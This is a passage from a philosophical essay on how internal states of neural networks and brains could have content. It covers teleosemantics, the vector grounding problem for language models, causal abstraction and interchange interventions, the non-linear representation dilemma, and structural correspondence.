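The training history doesn't always determine a single content. Suppose the network learned from 10,000 correctly labelled photographs, all taken in daylight. A direction for "horse" and a direction for "horse or cow at night" would have produced the same loss on every photograph, so training could not have favoured either. The same problem arises for the frog. If the photographs had included cows at night, labelled "cow", the direction for "horse" would have produced a lower loss. But if the annotators had mistaken those cows for horses, the network would have achieved a lower loss by repeating their mistake, and "what annotators call a horse" would fit the history better. Researchers who have the training data can check which of these happened, but no one can make the same check on the ponds where the frog's ancestors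 lived.

### The vector grounding problem

The question about annotators applies more broadly to large language models. They are first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training rewards the model for predicting "Sydney". Success depends on matching the text, whether or not the text is true, so it is doubtful that the model's internal states could have functions that concern cities at all.

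*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) connects this doubt to a puzzle that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI systems, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find another, but seems to have no way to learn what the characters stand for. The same puzzle arises for language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. The paper separates several things that people call "grounding", such as links between words and sensations, and argues that the important one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it refers to.

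The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states two conditions for grounding. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both conditions even if trained only on text.

For the informational condition, they point out that the things people write about influence what they write, so text carries information about those things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned about it through a chain of other people. A language model is one more link in such a chain. A correspondent made a similar comparison with blind people's knowledge of the visual world, and Harnad answered in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that indirect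 grounding through words was not what he had meant by grounding. The uranium example seems to show that a representation can refer to something its owner has only heard about. But people who hear about uranium already have many concepts acquired through perception and action, and a language model has no such starting point.

For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from ultimate functions that it may fulfil by predicting them. They look for ultimate functions mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. Workers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, usually under instructions to prefer truthful ones. Developers use the rankings to train a second model to predict how a person would rank an answer, then optimise the language model to score well on it. Coelho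 Mollo and Millière argue that because the workers are supposed to reward truth, the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and misrepresents when it produces a false one.

The conclusion is meant to apply to parts of the model as well as to its answers. In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that internal states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry the relevant information. Most of these states probably formed earlier, when the model was only predicting text, but fine-tuning could still give them a new function, as later selection did for penguins' flippers, which descend from limbs selected for flight. This could happen even to a direction that fine-tuning leaves almost unchanged, as long as fine-tuning would have altered or removed the direction if it had been less informative.

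A more serious difficulty is that the workers can reward only what they believe is true. If they share a false belief, training reinforces it. The case resembles Dretske's bacteria, with the workers' approval in place of the magnetic field and the truth in place of the oxygen-free sediment. A theory on which the bacteria's magnets represent the sediment could also allow a model's states to represent facts, but a theory on which the magnets represent only the magnetic field should probably hold that the model's states represent only the workers' approval. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu considers the vector grounding problem still unsolved.

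Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only from records of moves in a board game may come to keep track of the board, because that is an efficient way to predict the next move. These records are closely tied to the game, since its rules determine which moves can appear in them. They also conclude that some models that process images lack referential grounding, which they call surprising. CLIP, for example, learned to match images to captions, and they see no obvious way this training could have given it any other function. Robots whose training depends on whether their actions succeed are better candidates for grounding, because a robot that is supposed to lift a cup fails if the cup stays on the table, whatever anyone believes.

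A reader of the post objects that engineers also tune a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature, so that its internal states guide successful behaviour. If that history is enough for content, content is very common. A teleosemanticist could accept this, as some already accept that bacteria have states with content. Shea's requirement that states interact in internal processes might exclude the simplest controllers, but it isn't obvious which ones.

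Coelho Mollo takes a more cautious position in a 2026 conference talk, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. On this view, the best theories of representation in biology are unlikely to apply to current AI systems as they stand, because most such systems have no direct causal contact with the world and didn't evolve by natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training is the right kind of learning. The theories might apply after some changes, such as allowing indirect contact and artificial selection. One would then have to show that facts about the world explain why training favoured certain states. If people's representations of the world explain it instead, the states represent how a certain human population thinks, and a "horse" direction in a language model would be about people's idea of a horse.

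The remaining option is a new theory for networks. If it relies on information and selection, it may be the modified biological theory under another name. If it doesn't, researchers lose some of their justification for studying networks with methods from cognitive science, since those methods assume the older notion of representation. Coelho Mollo thinks philosophers should try anyway. One answer may also not fit all networks, because a robot trained on whether it grasps a cup and a model trained on web pages differ in the respects that make the biological theory hard to apply.

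### Identical weights, different histories

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. He has no history of selection or learning, so on the teleosemantic view nothing in his brain represents anything, although it works exactly as Davidson's did.

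Suppose that one network acquires its weights through training, and a random number generator happens to produce the same weights for another. Given the same photographs, the two networks have the same activations and outputs, and any intervention has the same effect on both. Yet on the teleosemantic view, the horse direction could represent horses only in the trained network. (A copy of a trained network is different, because its weights result from the original's training, much as we inherit hearts.) If this is right, a researcher who knows everything about a network's weights except where they came from can't tell what its states represent, or whether they represent anything.

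Most teleosemanticists accept the conclusion. They aim to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is, and they don't think our first reaction to an imaginary case is good evidence about that. Many other philosophers also hold that physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts refer to, because of differences in their surroundings or past. The coincidence is also unlikely ever to happen, since even a network with only 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If learning can supply functions, a replica that began to learn would also start to acquire contents. Heemskerk avoids the problem because functions in Cummins's sense don't depend on history.

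If two networks can behave identically while only one has content, what does content explain? Dretske answers by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. The activation is the triggering cause of the output "horse". The structuring cause is the fact that such activations carried information about horses during training, which explains why the network is now arranged so that this activation leads to that output. In the randomly generated network, the activation is still a triggering cause, but the arrangement is a coincidence. So content adds to a causal account by explaining how the system came to work as it does. It doesn't help a researcher predict what will happen if the activation is set to zero, because the weights already determine that.

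### Failing without being false

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection gives organisms functions but deny that functions yield truth conditions. Selection can explain why a frog responds to flies, and why a snap at a pellet is a failure. But a heart that stops also fails to perform its function, without representing anything falsely. Saying that the frog's detector misrepresented the pellet as food, and not just that it failed, assumes that the detector presented the world as being a certain way. Hutto and Myin think that natural selection can't supply this, since it favours whatever works, regardless of how the organism describes its target. They conclude that much simple cognition is directed at things in the world without representing them as anything.

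One reply is that some failures have more structure than a stopped heart. Dretske described systems that go into different states, s₁ to sₙ, for different values of some property, f₁ to fₙ, such as the orientation of a line. Suppose a frog's detector has one state for prey on the left and another for prey on the right, and each directs the tongue accordingly. If the "left" state occurs when the fly is on the right, the snap fails, but we can say that it would have succeeded had the fly been on the left. The other state has a different success condition. This mapping from states to success conditions gives us much of what we want from truth conditions. Hutto and Myin could answer that calling these success conditions truth conditions only renames them, and it is hard to see what further fact about a frog could settle this. The disagreement is more substantive for states that many different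 processes use, because those states can be accurate even when an action based on them fails for some other reason.

### Where representation begins

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different problem, which is that theories of content explain why a state represents one thing and not another, but not how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu argues that teleosemantics and several rival theories assume at some point that the system is already organised to represent. For example, in Dretske's period of learning, learning can recruit an indicator only if the system already has an architecture in which the indicator can take on the role it is recruited for. The theory therefore seems to start after the transition it was supposed to explain.

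Teleosemanticists could reply that the architecture needn't be representational. The first structure that pumped blood didn't yet have the function of pumping; it acquired that function because pumping helped the animal. Similarly, a state might happen to correlate with food and cause a movement, and come to represent food only once this arrangement had succeeded often enough for selection to favour it. This seems a good answer for the frog. But Wu's target includes only states whose errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not merely by an observer's standards. The frog's detector probably doesn't qualify, because a frog that keeps snapping at pellets shows no sign of registering a mistake.

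### Content from error correction

Buckner's alternative centres on this capacity to register mistakes. While Dretske and Millikan appeal to the past conditions under which a state proved useful, Buckner proposes that a representation's content is whatever it reliably comes to track better as the system learns from its failed predictions. Consider a young bird that pecks at flies, seeds and bits of gravel, expecting food each time. It finds that gravel is not food and gradually gets better at pecking only at prey. At first, its internal state correlates best with small dark specks. But because the bird's own corrections move the state towards prey, the state represents prey from the start, and the early pecks at gravel were mistakes.

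Buckner's forward-looking account leaves plenty of room for error without leaving the content entirely open, and the standard comes from the animal's own responses. It also helps with a reader's complaint about Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue, that people can mistake a comet for a star although neither matters much to the observer's evolutionary fitness. On Buckner's account, a stargazer who would notice the comet's movement on the following nights and revise the judgement has made a mistake, whether or not it ever mattered to anyone's survival. Frogs learn much less flexibly, and Buckner allows that modest contents such as "small dark moving thing" look more suitable for them. Backward-looking theories may then be right about some systems and the forward-looking theory about others.

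Buckner's account doesn't transfer easily to the horse direction. It attributes contents to whole agents, which explore their surroundings and check their expectations, whereas the direction is part of a network that only classifies the photographs it receives. The network corrects its errors during training, but training usually stops before anyone uses the network. After that, it responds to the same photograph of a cow at night in the same way every time. If training continued, the kind of training would determine what the direction came to track. With more correctly labelled photographs of cows at night, it would probably come closer to tracking horses. A language model trained further to predict web pages would get better at predicting them, including those that are wrong about Australia.

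## The mechanistic view: content from a role in a computation

On the mechanistic view, a state's content depends on its role in the computation that produces behaviour. For example, a state represents that two faces have the same expression if it depends on whether they do, and if later steps use it just as an algorithm for comparing faces would use the answer. A network that got its weights by chance therefore has the same contents as a trained network that computes exactly the same thing, whereas on the teleosemantic view the chance network represents nothing.

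The view must explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out, or implement, one algorithm rather than another. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that it takes only a mapping under which the physical states follow one another as the algorithm's states do. He and John Searle later argued that this makes implementation trivial, because such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the system must also break down into parts whose causal relations match those within the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define this idea precisely in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Roughly, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the system.

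### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. Variables without parents, such as the inputs, have fixed values. Running the model means starting with these values and computing the others from them until every variable has a value.

An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, so the variable keeps that value regardless of its parents' values. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable would have had on a different input. Interpretability researchers often call this activation patching.

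Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983, now known as hierarchical equality. A participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. If one pair consists of two different shapes and the other of a smiling and a frowning face, the answer is yes. If the two shapes were the same, the answer would be no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

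An obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. As a causal model, it is a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't:

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

Here A₁ and A₂ stand for the shapes, A₃ and A₄ for the faces, and C = 1 means "yes".

A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each unit. The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is what remains when we ignore some of the network's details in a causally consistent way. More exactly, let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. We assign to each variable of H a group of variables in L. The groups must not overlap, though some variables of L may belong to none. For each group we also choose a function that converts its members' values into a value of the H variable.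 Together these functions give a map τ from states of L to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on the groups to interventions on H. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and convert the result into the circuit's terms. On the right side, we convert the intervention first and then run the circuit. If the two results always agree, the circuit correctly predicts what the network would do under each of these interventions.

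### Checking the circuit against a network

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that the circuit abstracts. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

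If we write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄, then p is the size of the difference between the shapes and q is the size of the difference between the faces. The second hidden layer and the output are

k₁ = ReLU(p − q), k₂ = ReLU(q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If the last two weights are printed as 0.99, the minus signs are missing. With positive weights, two different shapes and two different faces would give y = 1.98, which means "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

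To match the circuit to the network, we pair each Aᵢ with xᵢ and C with y. B₁ corresponds to the pair h₁ and h₂, and is 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. No variable in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

Suppose 1 stands for a diamond or a smile, and 0 for a square or a frown. Input I shows two diamonds, then a smiling face and a frowning one. Input II shows a square and a diamond, then two smiling faces. The last column of the table shows what happens when the network processes input I with h₁ and h₂ set to their values from input II.

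| | Input I | Input II | Input I with h₁, h₂ from input II |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| B₁, B₂ in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Circuit's answer | no | no | yes |

Both inputs produce "no", but the mixture produces "yes". We can predict this from the circuit, because the swap sets B₁ to 0 while B₂ is already 0. The network's ordinary answers alone would have given us no reason to expect it.

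The match holds for every such swap. The later layers depend on the first hidden layer only through p and q, which are each either 0 or 1 when the inputs are 0s and 1s. The output is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they differ, as the circuit requires.

It doesn't hold for every intervention. Suppose the faces match and we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, a combination that no input of zeros and ones can produce. Because the two units are equal, the circuit counts the shapes as matching and outputs "yes". But p is now 2, so y is 0.02 and the network outputs "no". The definition avoids this by leaving the conversion undefined for values that never occur in normal running. The circuit therefore describes how the network behaves within its usual range of states, and pushing a unit far outside that range may reveal little about what it normally does.

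### From role to content

B₂ appears to meet Harding's three criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. Its value correlates perfectly with whether the expressions match, and the last gate needs this information to give the right answer. If somebody sets B₂ to 0 when both faces are smiling, it wrongly indicates that the expressions differ, and the answer will be wrong too. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network inherit the content of the variable they implement, so h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the expressions match.

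This account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents. If we connected the last two inputs to a device that detects colours, the same units with the same weights would represent whether two colours match. So the mechanistic view explains how intermediate states get their contents once something else has settled what the inputs and outputs are about. In the animal-photograph network, it could explain why an intermediate state represents a mane or a hoof, but we couldn't use it to determine whether the output "horse" is about horses or about whatever the annotators called horses.

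Errors that occur during normal operation are harder to explain than errors caused by an intervention. A network that compares 20 facial expressions might correctly handle 189 of the 190 possible pairs of different expressions, but always treat a smile and a smirk as a match. We would naturally say that one of its states misrepresents these two expressions as the same, and that this causes the wrong answer.

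But we could patch the circuit so that B₂ is 1 if the expressions match or if one is a smile and the other a smirk. The original circuit mispredicts what the network does with smirks, while the patched one predicts everything the network does. Strictly speaking, then, the network implements the patched circuit, and the state accurately represents "matching, or a smile and a smirk". Under a model that fits the network perfectly, its mistakes no longer count as mistakes. This is the same disjunction problem as with the cow at night, with an algorithm in place of a correlation.

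Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation is possible only if a less accurate abstraction can sometimes be the better one. They mention two possible reasons to prefer the original circuit. One, which is Buckner's idea, is that the larger system might treat the answer about smirks as an error and tend to correct it. The other is that the original circuit is simpler, and simple algorithms often make better predictions about new cases. Simplicity counts against "a smile and a smirk" and against "horse or cow at night". It helps less with the frog, because whether "food" or "small dark moving thing" is simpler seems to depend on the language we use to describe them.

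### Rotated variables

The small network is unusually tidy because somebody designed it. In work from 2024, Geiger and different co-authors trained a network on hierarchical equality and found no groups of units that corresponded to the circuit's variables. They found the circuit only after rotating the space of a hidden layer's activations, so that the variables lay along new directions rather than in particular units.

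A pair of units is enough to show what rotation does. Suppose a network stores two quantities, s and t, in units u and v like this:

u = (s − t)/√2, v = (s + t)/√2

When s and t are both 1, u is 0 and v is about 1.41. When s is 0 and t is 1, u is about −0.71 and v is about 0.71. Both units depend on both quantities, so replacing one unit's value with its value from another input would change both s and t. If we instead rotate the space by 45 degrees, s and t become separate coordinates. We can then replace s with its value from another input, leave t alone, and rotate back before the network continues. This changes both units, but s is the only variable of the algorithm that changes.

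Rotation is an example of a translation, a one-to-one redescription of a model's states in new variables that loses no information. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This definition does not specify which translations to allow. Allowing none would exclude the trained network, and perhaps most other trained networks.

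### Vehicles that share all their neurons

If variables are directions, several vehicles can share the same units. Burnston and Shea disagree on a similar question about brains. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston takes Shea's theory of content to imply that each content in an algorithm has its own physical part of the system, and that the causal steps between these parts correspond to the algorithm's steps. Burnston calls this view "algorithmic homuncularism" and argues that parts of the brain don't work that way.

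One of his examples is an experiment that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys watched moving dots of two colours. A cue indicated whether they should judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by moving their eyes. Most of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. The researchers therefore analysed the cells together, reducing their activity to the 12 dimensions that captured most of the variation. In this space they found a direction for each aspect of the task. Motion and colour both affected the cells' combined activity under either cue, but only the relevant one moved it steadily towards a choice.

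Shea describes this population as containing one vehicle for the cue and another that varies in two ways, with motion and with colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't instead count three vehicles, or a single vehicle that varies in three ways. Since the same cells contribute to every variable, their physical arrangement doesn't seem to favour one count. Timing doesn't help either, because the population has a position along every task direction throughout the trial, so there is no stage at which it carries the inputs but not yet the choice.

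Burnston finds the same problem in research on how monkeys choose between rewards. In an influential model based on economic theory, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex first represent the value of each option, and other cells then compute the value of the chosen one. In 2015, Hunt and colleagues found that cells' correlation with chosen value disappeared after controlling for how quickly the population's activity built up. Activity builds up faster when the options are valuable, so the correlation may be a by-product of choosing rather than a step in it. A year later, Rich and Wallis found that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex switched back and forth between the values of the two available options before the monkey chose, and switched more often when the values were close. This looks more like continuing deliberation than a single comparison.

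Burnston proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content affects the system's activity in its own way, and if these effects together enable the system to perform its task. The vehicles can then share every cell, so these populations can still represent something.

This proposal fits well with translation. Two directions in the same group of units can be separate variables in a causal model, so shared cells are a problem for Shea only if "part" has to mean a group of cells. The argument about timing seems stronger, because although we could give the causal model a new variable for every moment, the result might be a long chain of nearly identical steps that is little like "compare the values, then choose". But the researchers pooled all the cells before they looked for directions, so their success with whole-population descriptions doesn't rule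 out a finer division. Changing the activity along one direction at one moment, and leaving the rest alone, would be a better test.

### Any network, any algorithm

Rotation is a modest translation, but Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that requires a much stranger one. One of its variables, D₁, records whether the shapes match. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies it. Nothing in this circuit compares the faces separately, but if we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as XNOR(D₁, D₂), B₂ will always have the right value. For example, if the shapes match and the final answer is "no", the faces must differ, and XNOR(1, 0) is 0.

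After this translation, the strange circuit implements the original one, but the interventions are peculiar. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it compares only the faces. Geiger and colleagues suggest thinking of the vehicle for "the shapes match" in terms of the operation that makes the circuit represent that content, since the vehicle is no longer a state or a direction.

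Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom has no useful limit. If we allow any one-to-one translation within each layer, a network implements every algorithm that solves the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
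- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each of the possible outputs.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real networks. For instance, they show that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption almost surely before training, if we ignore rounding. Some language models might violate the third because no activations would make them produce certain words, but this seems to be rare.

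The shapes-and-faces task shows how the proof works. It has 16 possible inputs, numbered 1 to 16. In a layer of a network that solves the task, each input produces a different pattern of activations, so we can name each pattern by writing its input's number three times, as in (7, 7, 7) for input 7. We assign the first number to B₁ and the second to B₂, and keep the third spare. Each number identifies the input, so we can find the right value of B₁ or B₂ by running the circuit on that input ourselves.

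Suppose the network is processing input 7 and we swap in the first number from input 12. The result is (12, 7, 7). No input produces a pattern with this name, so we can choose which pattern it names. We work out the circuit's answer when B₁ comes from input 12 and B₂ comes from input 7, find an unused pattern that the later layers turn into that answer, and call it (12, 7, 7). Once we have done this for every combination, the circuit predicts the result of every swap, but it does so because we chose the names to fit its answers. We could do the same for any other algorithm that solves the task.

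Under the assumptions, some patterns remain unused even with infinitely many inputs, because the inputs are countable, whereas a layer of real-valued units has uncountably many patterns that lead to any given answer. The spare number matters when the algorithm's variables are spread over several layers, because it carries information about earlier variables past the swap.

The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so it doesn't imply that a network that compares faces implements a chess program. It also concerns idealised networks. In a real computer, a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values, too few to give every sentence its own number. Still, the theorem shows that Chalmers's demand for matching causal structure isn't enough to rule out trivial implementations. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, its states play the roles of all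 those algorithms' variables. On the mechanistic view, those states then have far too many contents for any of them to explain much.

### Learning the map from data

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that a researcher could find it, or would find it by accident. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary training can produce such maps. They used distributed alignment search, the method behind the rotation result. A researcher first chooses how many coordinates to assign to each variable of the algorithm. A program then adjusts the map so that swapping those coordinates between inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts. The score is the percentage of new swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

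They compared maps that leave the units as they are, linear maps similar to rotations, and flexible non-linear maps that are themselves small neural networks. In one experiment they trained networks with three layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality, reaching over 99% accuracy, and tried to match them to three algorithms:

- Compare both pairs, then compare the results.
- Compare only the first pair, then do everything else in one step.
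- Copy the first object, then do everything else in one step.

With linear maps, the scores for the two algorithms that begin with a comparison fell sharply in the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network makes these comparisons early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer supported this conclusion. The algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50%, roughly chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough to find a match for it. Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn, but this is true only for the copying algorithm.

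Sutter and colleagues also applied non-linear maps to untrained networks with random weights. For the algorithm that compares both pairs, the best score was over 80%.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, *untrained* models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest models, which never learned the task, matched the algorithm somewhat less well after training than before.

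The experiments show that the problem extends beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover these untrained models because they don't solve the task. The map is probably computing the answer itself. A random network still carries information about the sentence, and some activations in its middle layer will make it output "Ana". A flexible map can learn to work out the answer from that information and then choose those activations, so the network only has to pass information to the map and turn the chosen activations into an output.

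But with untrained models, a map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names scored low on sentences with other names. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for names in general.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply is to forbid non-linear maps, which gives a sensible result in the largest Pythia model. That model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

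There is also reason to expect linear maps to be informative, because each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and can therefore extract the position along a direction in one step. Extracting a complicated non-linear code would take the network several more steps. Neuroscientists who look for information that a simple linear decoder can extract rely on a similar argument.

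Researchers who consider only linear maps can't discover that a network uses a non-linear code, and some networks do use one. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a length, so the same direction held information about several places at once. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, and a non-linear code reported in a network trained on the board game Othello later turned out to have a linear alternative. This gives the linear reply some support, but most researchers have looked only for linear codes.

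Linear maps can also do some of the network's computation. In the experiments, they were sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that they had partly learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable, but say that they can't formally justify this. They recommend linear maps when a researcher has independent reasons to expect a linear code. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has shown how to make that tradeoff. Earlier researchers faced the same choice when they trained probes to read information from activations.

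### Content from outside the computation

Another reply is that a state can play a role in an algorithm only if it already has suitable content. Jerry Fodor's slogan for this was "no computation without representation". One could then say that nothing in the strange circuit represents whether the faces match, so the circuit doesn't implement an algorithm that compares faces.

This may well exclude the artificial cases, but it abandons the mechanistic view's central claim that a state's role in a computation explains its content. If we need the content to identify the computation, some other theory has to supply the content, and the computation can only help us describe what happens to it afterwards.

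Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, argues that we should first explain computation without mentioning content, and then use it to help explain representation. On the account he favours, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states by a rule that depends only on certain ways in which they vary. A logic gate, for example, may respond to whether a voltage is high or low but not to the wire's temperature. The mechanism gets its function from natural selection, as the heart does, or from design. The theory therefore uses purpose to explain computation, and purpose need not determine content directly.

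Coelho Mollo thinks that accounts based only on causal structure, like Chalmers's, make nearly everything a computer, since nearly everything has causal structure. They also don't allow for miscomputation, in which a system computes something other than what it is supposed to. On his own account, the brain's blood vessels don't compute, because that isn't their function, so they can't represent anything either.

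The account also distinguishes two kinds of error. If a gate in the face-comparing circuit breaks and outputs 1 when it should output 0, the circuit miscomputes. If somebody paints a smile on a frowning face, the circuit will misrepresent the expression even if every gate works correctly. A theory with only one notion of error cannot easily explain the difference between these cases.

Coelho Mollo also uses the account to answer Rosa Cao's problem for teleosemantics. A neuron deep inside the brain responds to other neurons and affects still others, so its function may not involve anything outside the head. Its content would then be something like "the preceding neuron is active", which adds nothing to a causal description. Coelho Mollo replies that such a neuron can have a useful *computational* function without representing anything. Selection favours the brain's overall way of turning sensory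 input into movement, and each component's function is to contribute to that process. Some components might also represent, if they correspond in the right way to features of the environment. Or perhaps only the whole organism or brain represents, and its internal states merely compute. He doesn't choose between these options, but the second would mean giving up sub-personal representation.

This account may not escape the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. Training or natural selection may give a system the function of solving a task, but every algorithm in the theorem solves the same task. To choose among them, Coelho Mollo needs the system's actual components to determine how the work is divided. That would exclude variables that exist only in a researcher's naming scheme. But if components have to be physical parts, it would also exclude the rotated variables in the trained network, which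 interpretability researchers surely want to include. One could count a direction as a component when the next layer's weights read along it, and the account would then support something close to the linear reply.

### Predicting what the system will do next

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the unrestricted definition of implementation. If a translation exists, however strange, we can use the algorithm to work out how to control the system, and in their view this is enough for implementation. The strange translations lack explanatory value. Researchers usually want to use an algorithm to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and there is no reason to expect a translation made to fit known cases to help with this.

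Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child uses the circuit of three gates. If the child can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect correct answers when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we would have to say that the state we identified with B₂ represents sameness of faces, or sameness within some narrow range, but not sameness in general. The content we attribute to the state therefore depends on the range of inputs for which the algorithm still describes what the child does.

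This explains what was wrong with the maps for the untrained language models, which worked on new combinations of familiar names but failed on new names. A researcher who concluded from them that a state represents who is giving would have expected successes that didn't occur. Testing on held-out data therefore isn't enough when the data come from the same source as the training examples. The new inputs have to differ from those examples in some way that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

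Prediction doesn't solve every problem about content, though. If mouth shape and expression go together in every face the system meets, the difference between "the expressions match" and "the mouths have the same shape" may never affect the answer. The patched circuit for smiles and smirks is a harder case, because it predicts the network's behaviour perfectly on every pair, old or new. A researcher who cares only about prediction therefore has no reason to give it up. To call the answer about smirks an error, we need a standard that the network fails to meet, and we can't get that standard from its future behaviour alone.

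Geiger and colleagues conclude that we also need to know how a system learns, since a good algorithm should predict how the system will change with further training. This brings the mechanistic view closer to Buckner's, but doesn't make it a theory based on history. The same further training would change a trained network and its chance duplicate in the same way, so a test based on prediction can't distinguish them.

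## Structural correspondence: internal states as maps

A street map helps a visitor because its layout matches the city's. Some philosophers think internal states can represent things in the same way. Our examples so far have mostly concerned what a single state stands for, such as a high activation along the horse direction. On the structural view, a whole set of states represents a domain when relations among the states mirror relations among the things in the domain, and the system uses this match to do something.

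### Preserving relations

A mapping that preserves relations is a homomorphism. Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and let D be a set of things in the world with a relation S among them. A function f from V to D is a homomorphism if, for all states v₁ and v₂,

R(v₁, v₂) implies S(f(v₁), f(v₂))

If f also pairs the states with the things one to one, and the implication holds in both directions, f is an isomorphism.

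R and S can be different relations. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes place cells in the mammalian hippocampus as perhaps the most famous example. Each place cell fires most when the animal is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other strongly. The strength of the connections between cells mirrors the nearness of the places they represent, regardless of where the cells are in the brain.

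Suppose a network layer has two units, and the names of four cities produce these activations: Madrid (0, 0), Paris (0, 3), Berlin (2, 4) and Warsaw (3, 5).

| Pair | Distance between cities | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin–Warsaw | 520 km | 1.41 |
| Paris–Berlin | 880 km | 2.24 |
| Madrid–Paris | 1,050 km | 3.00 |
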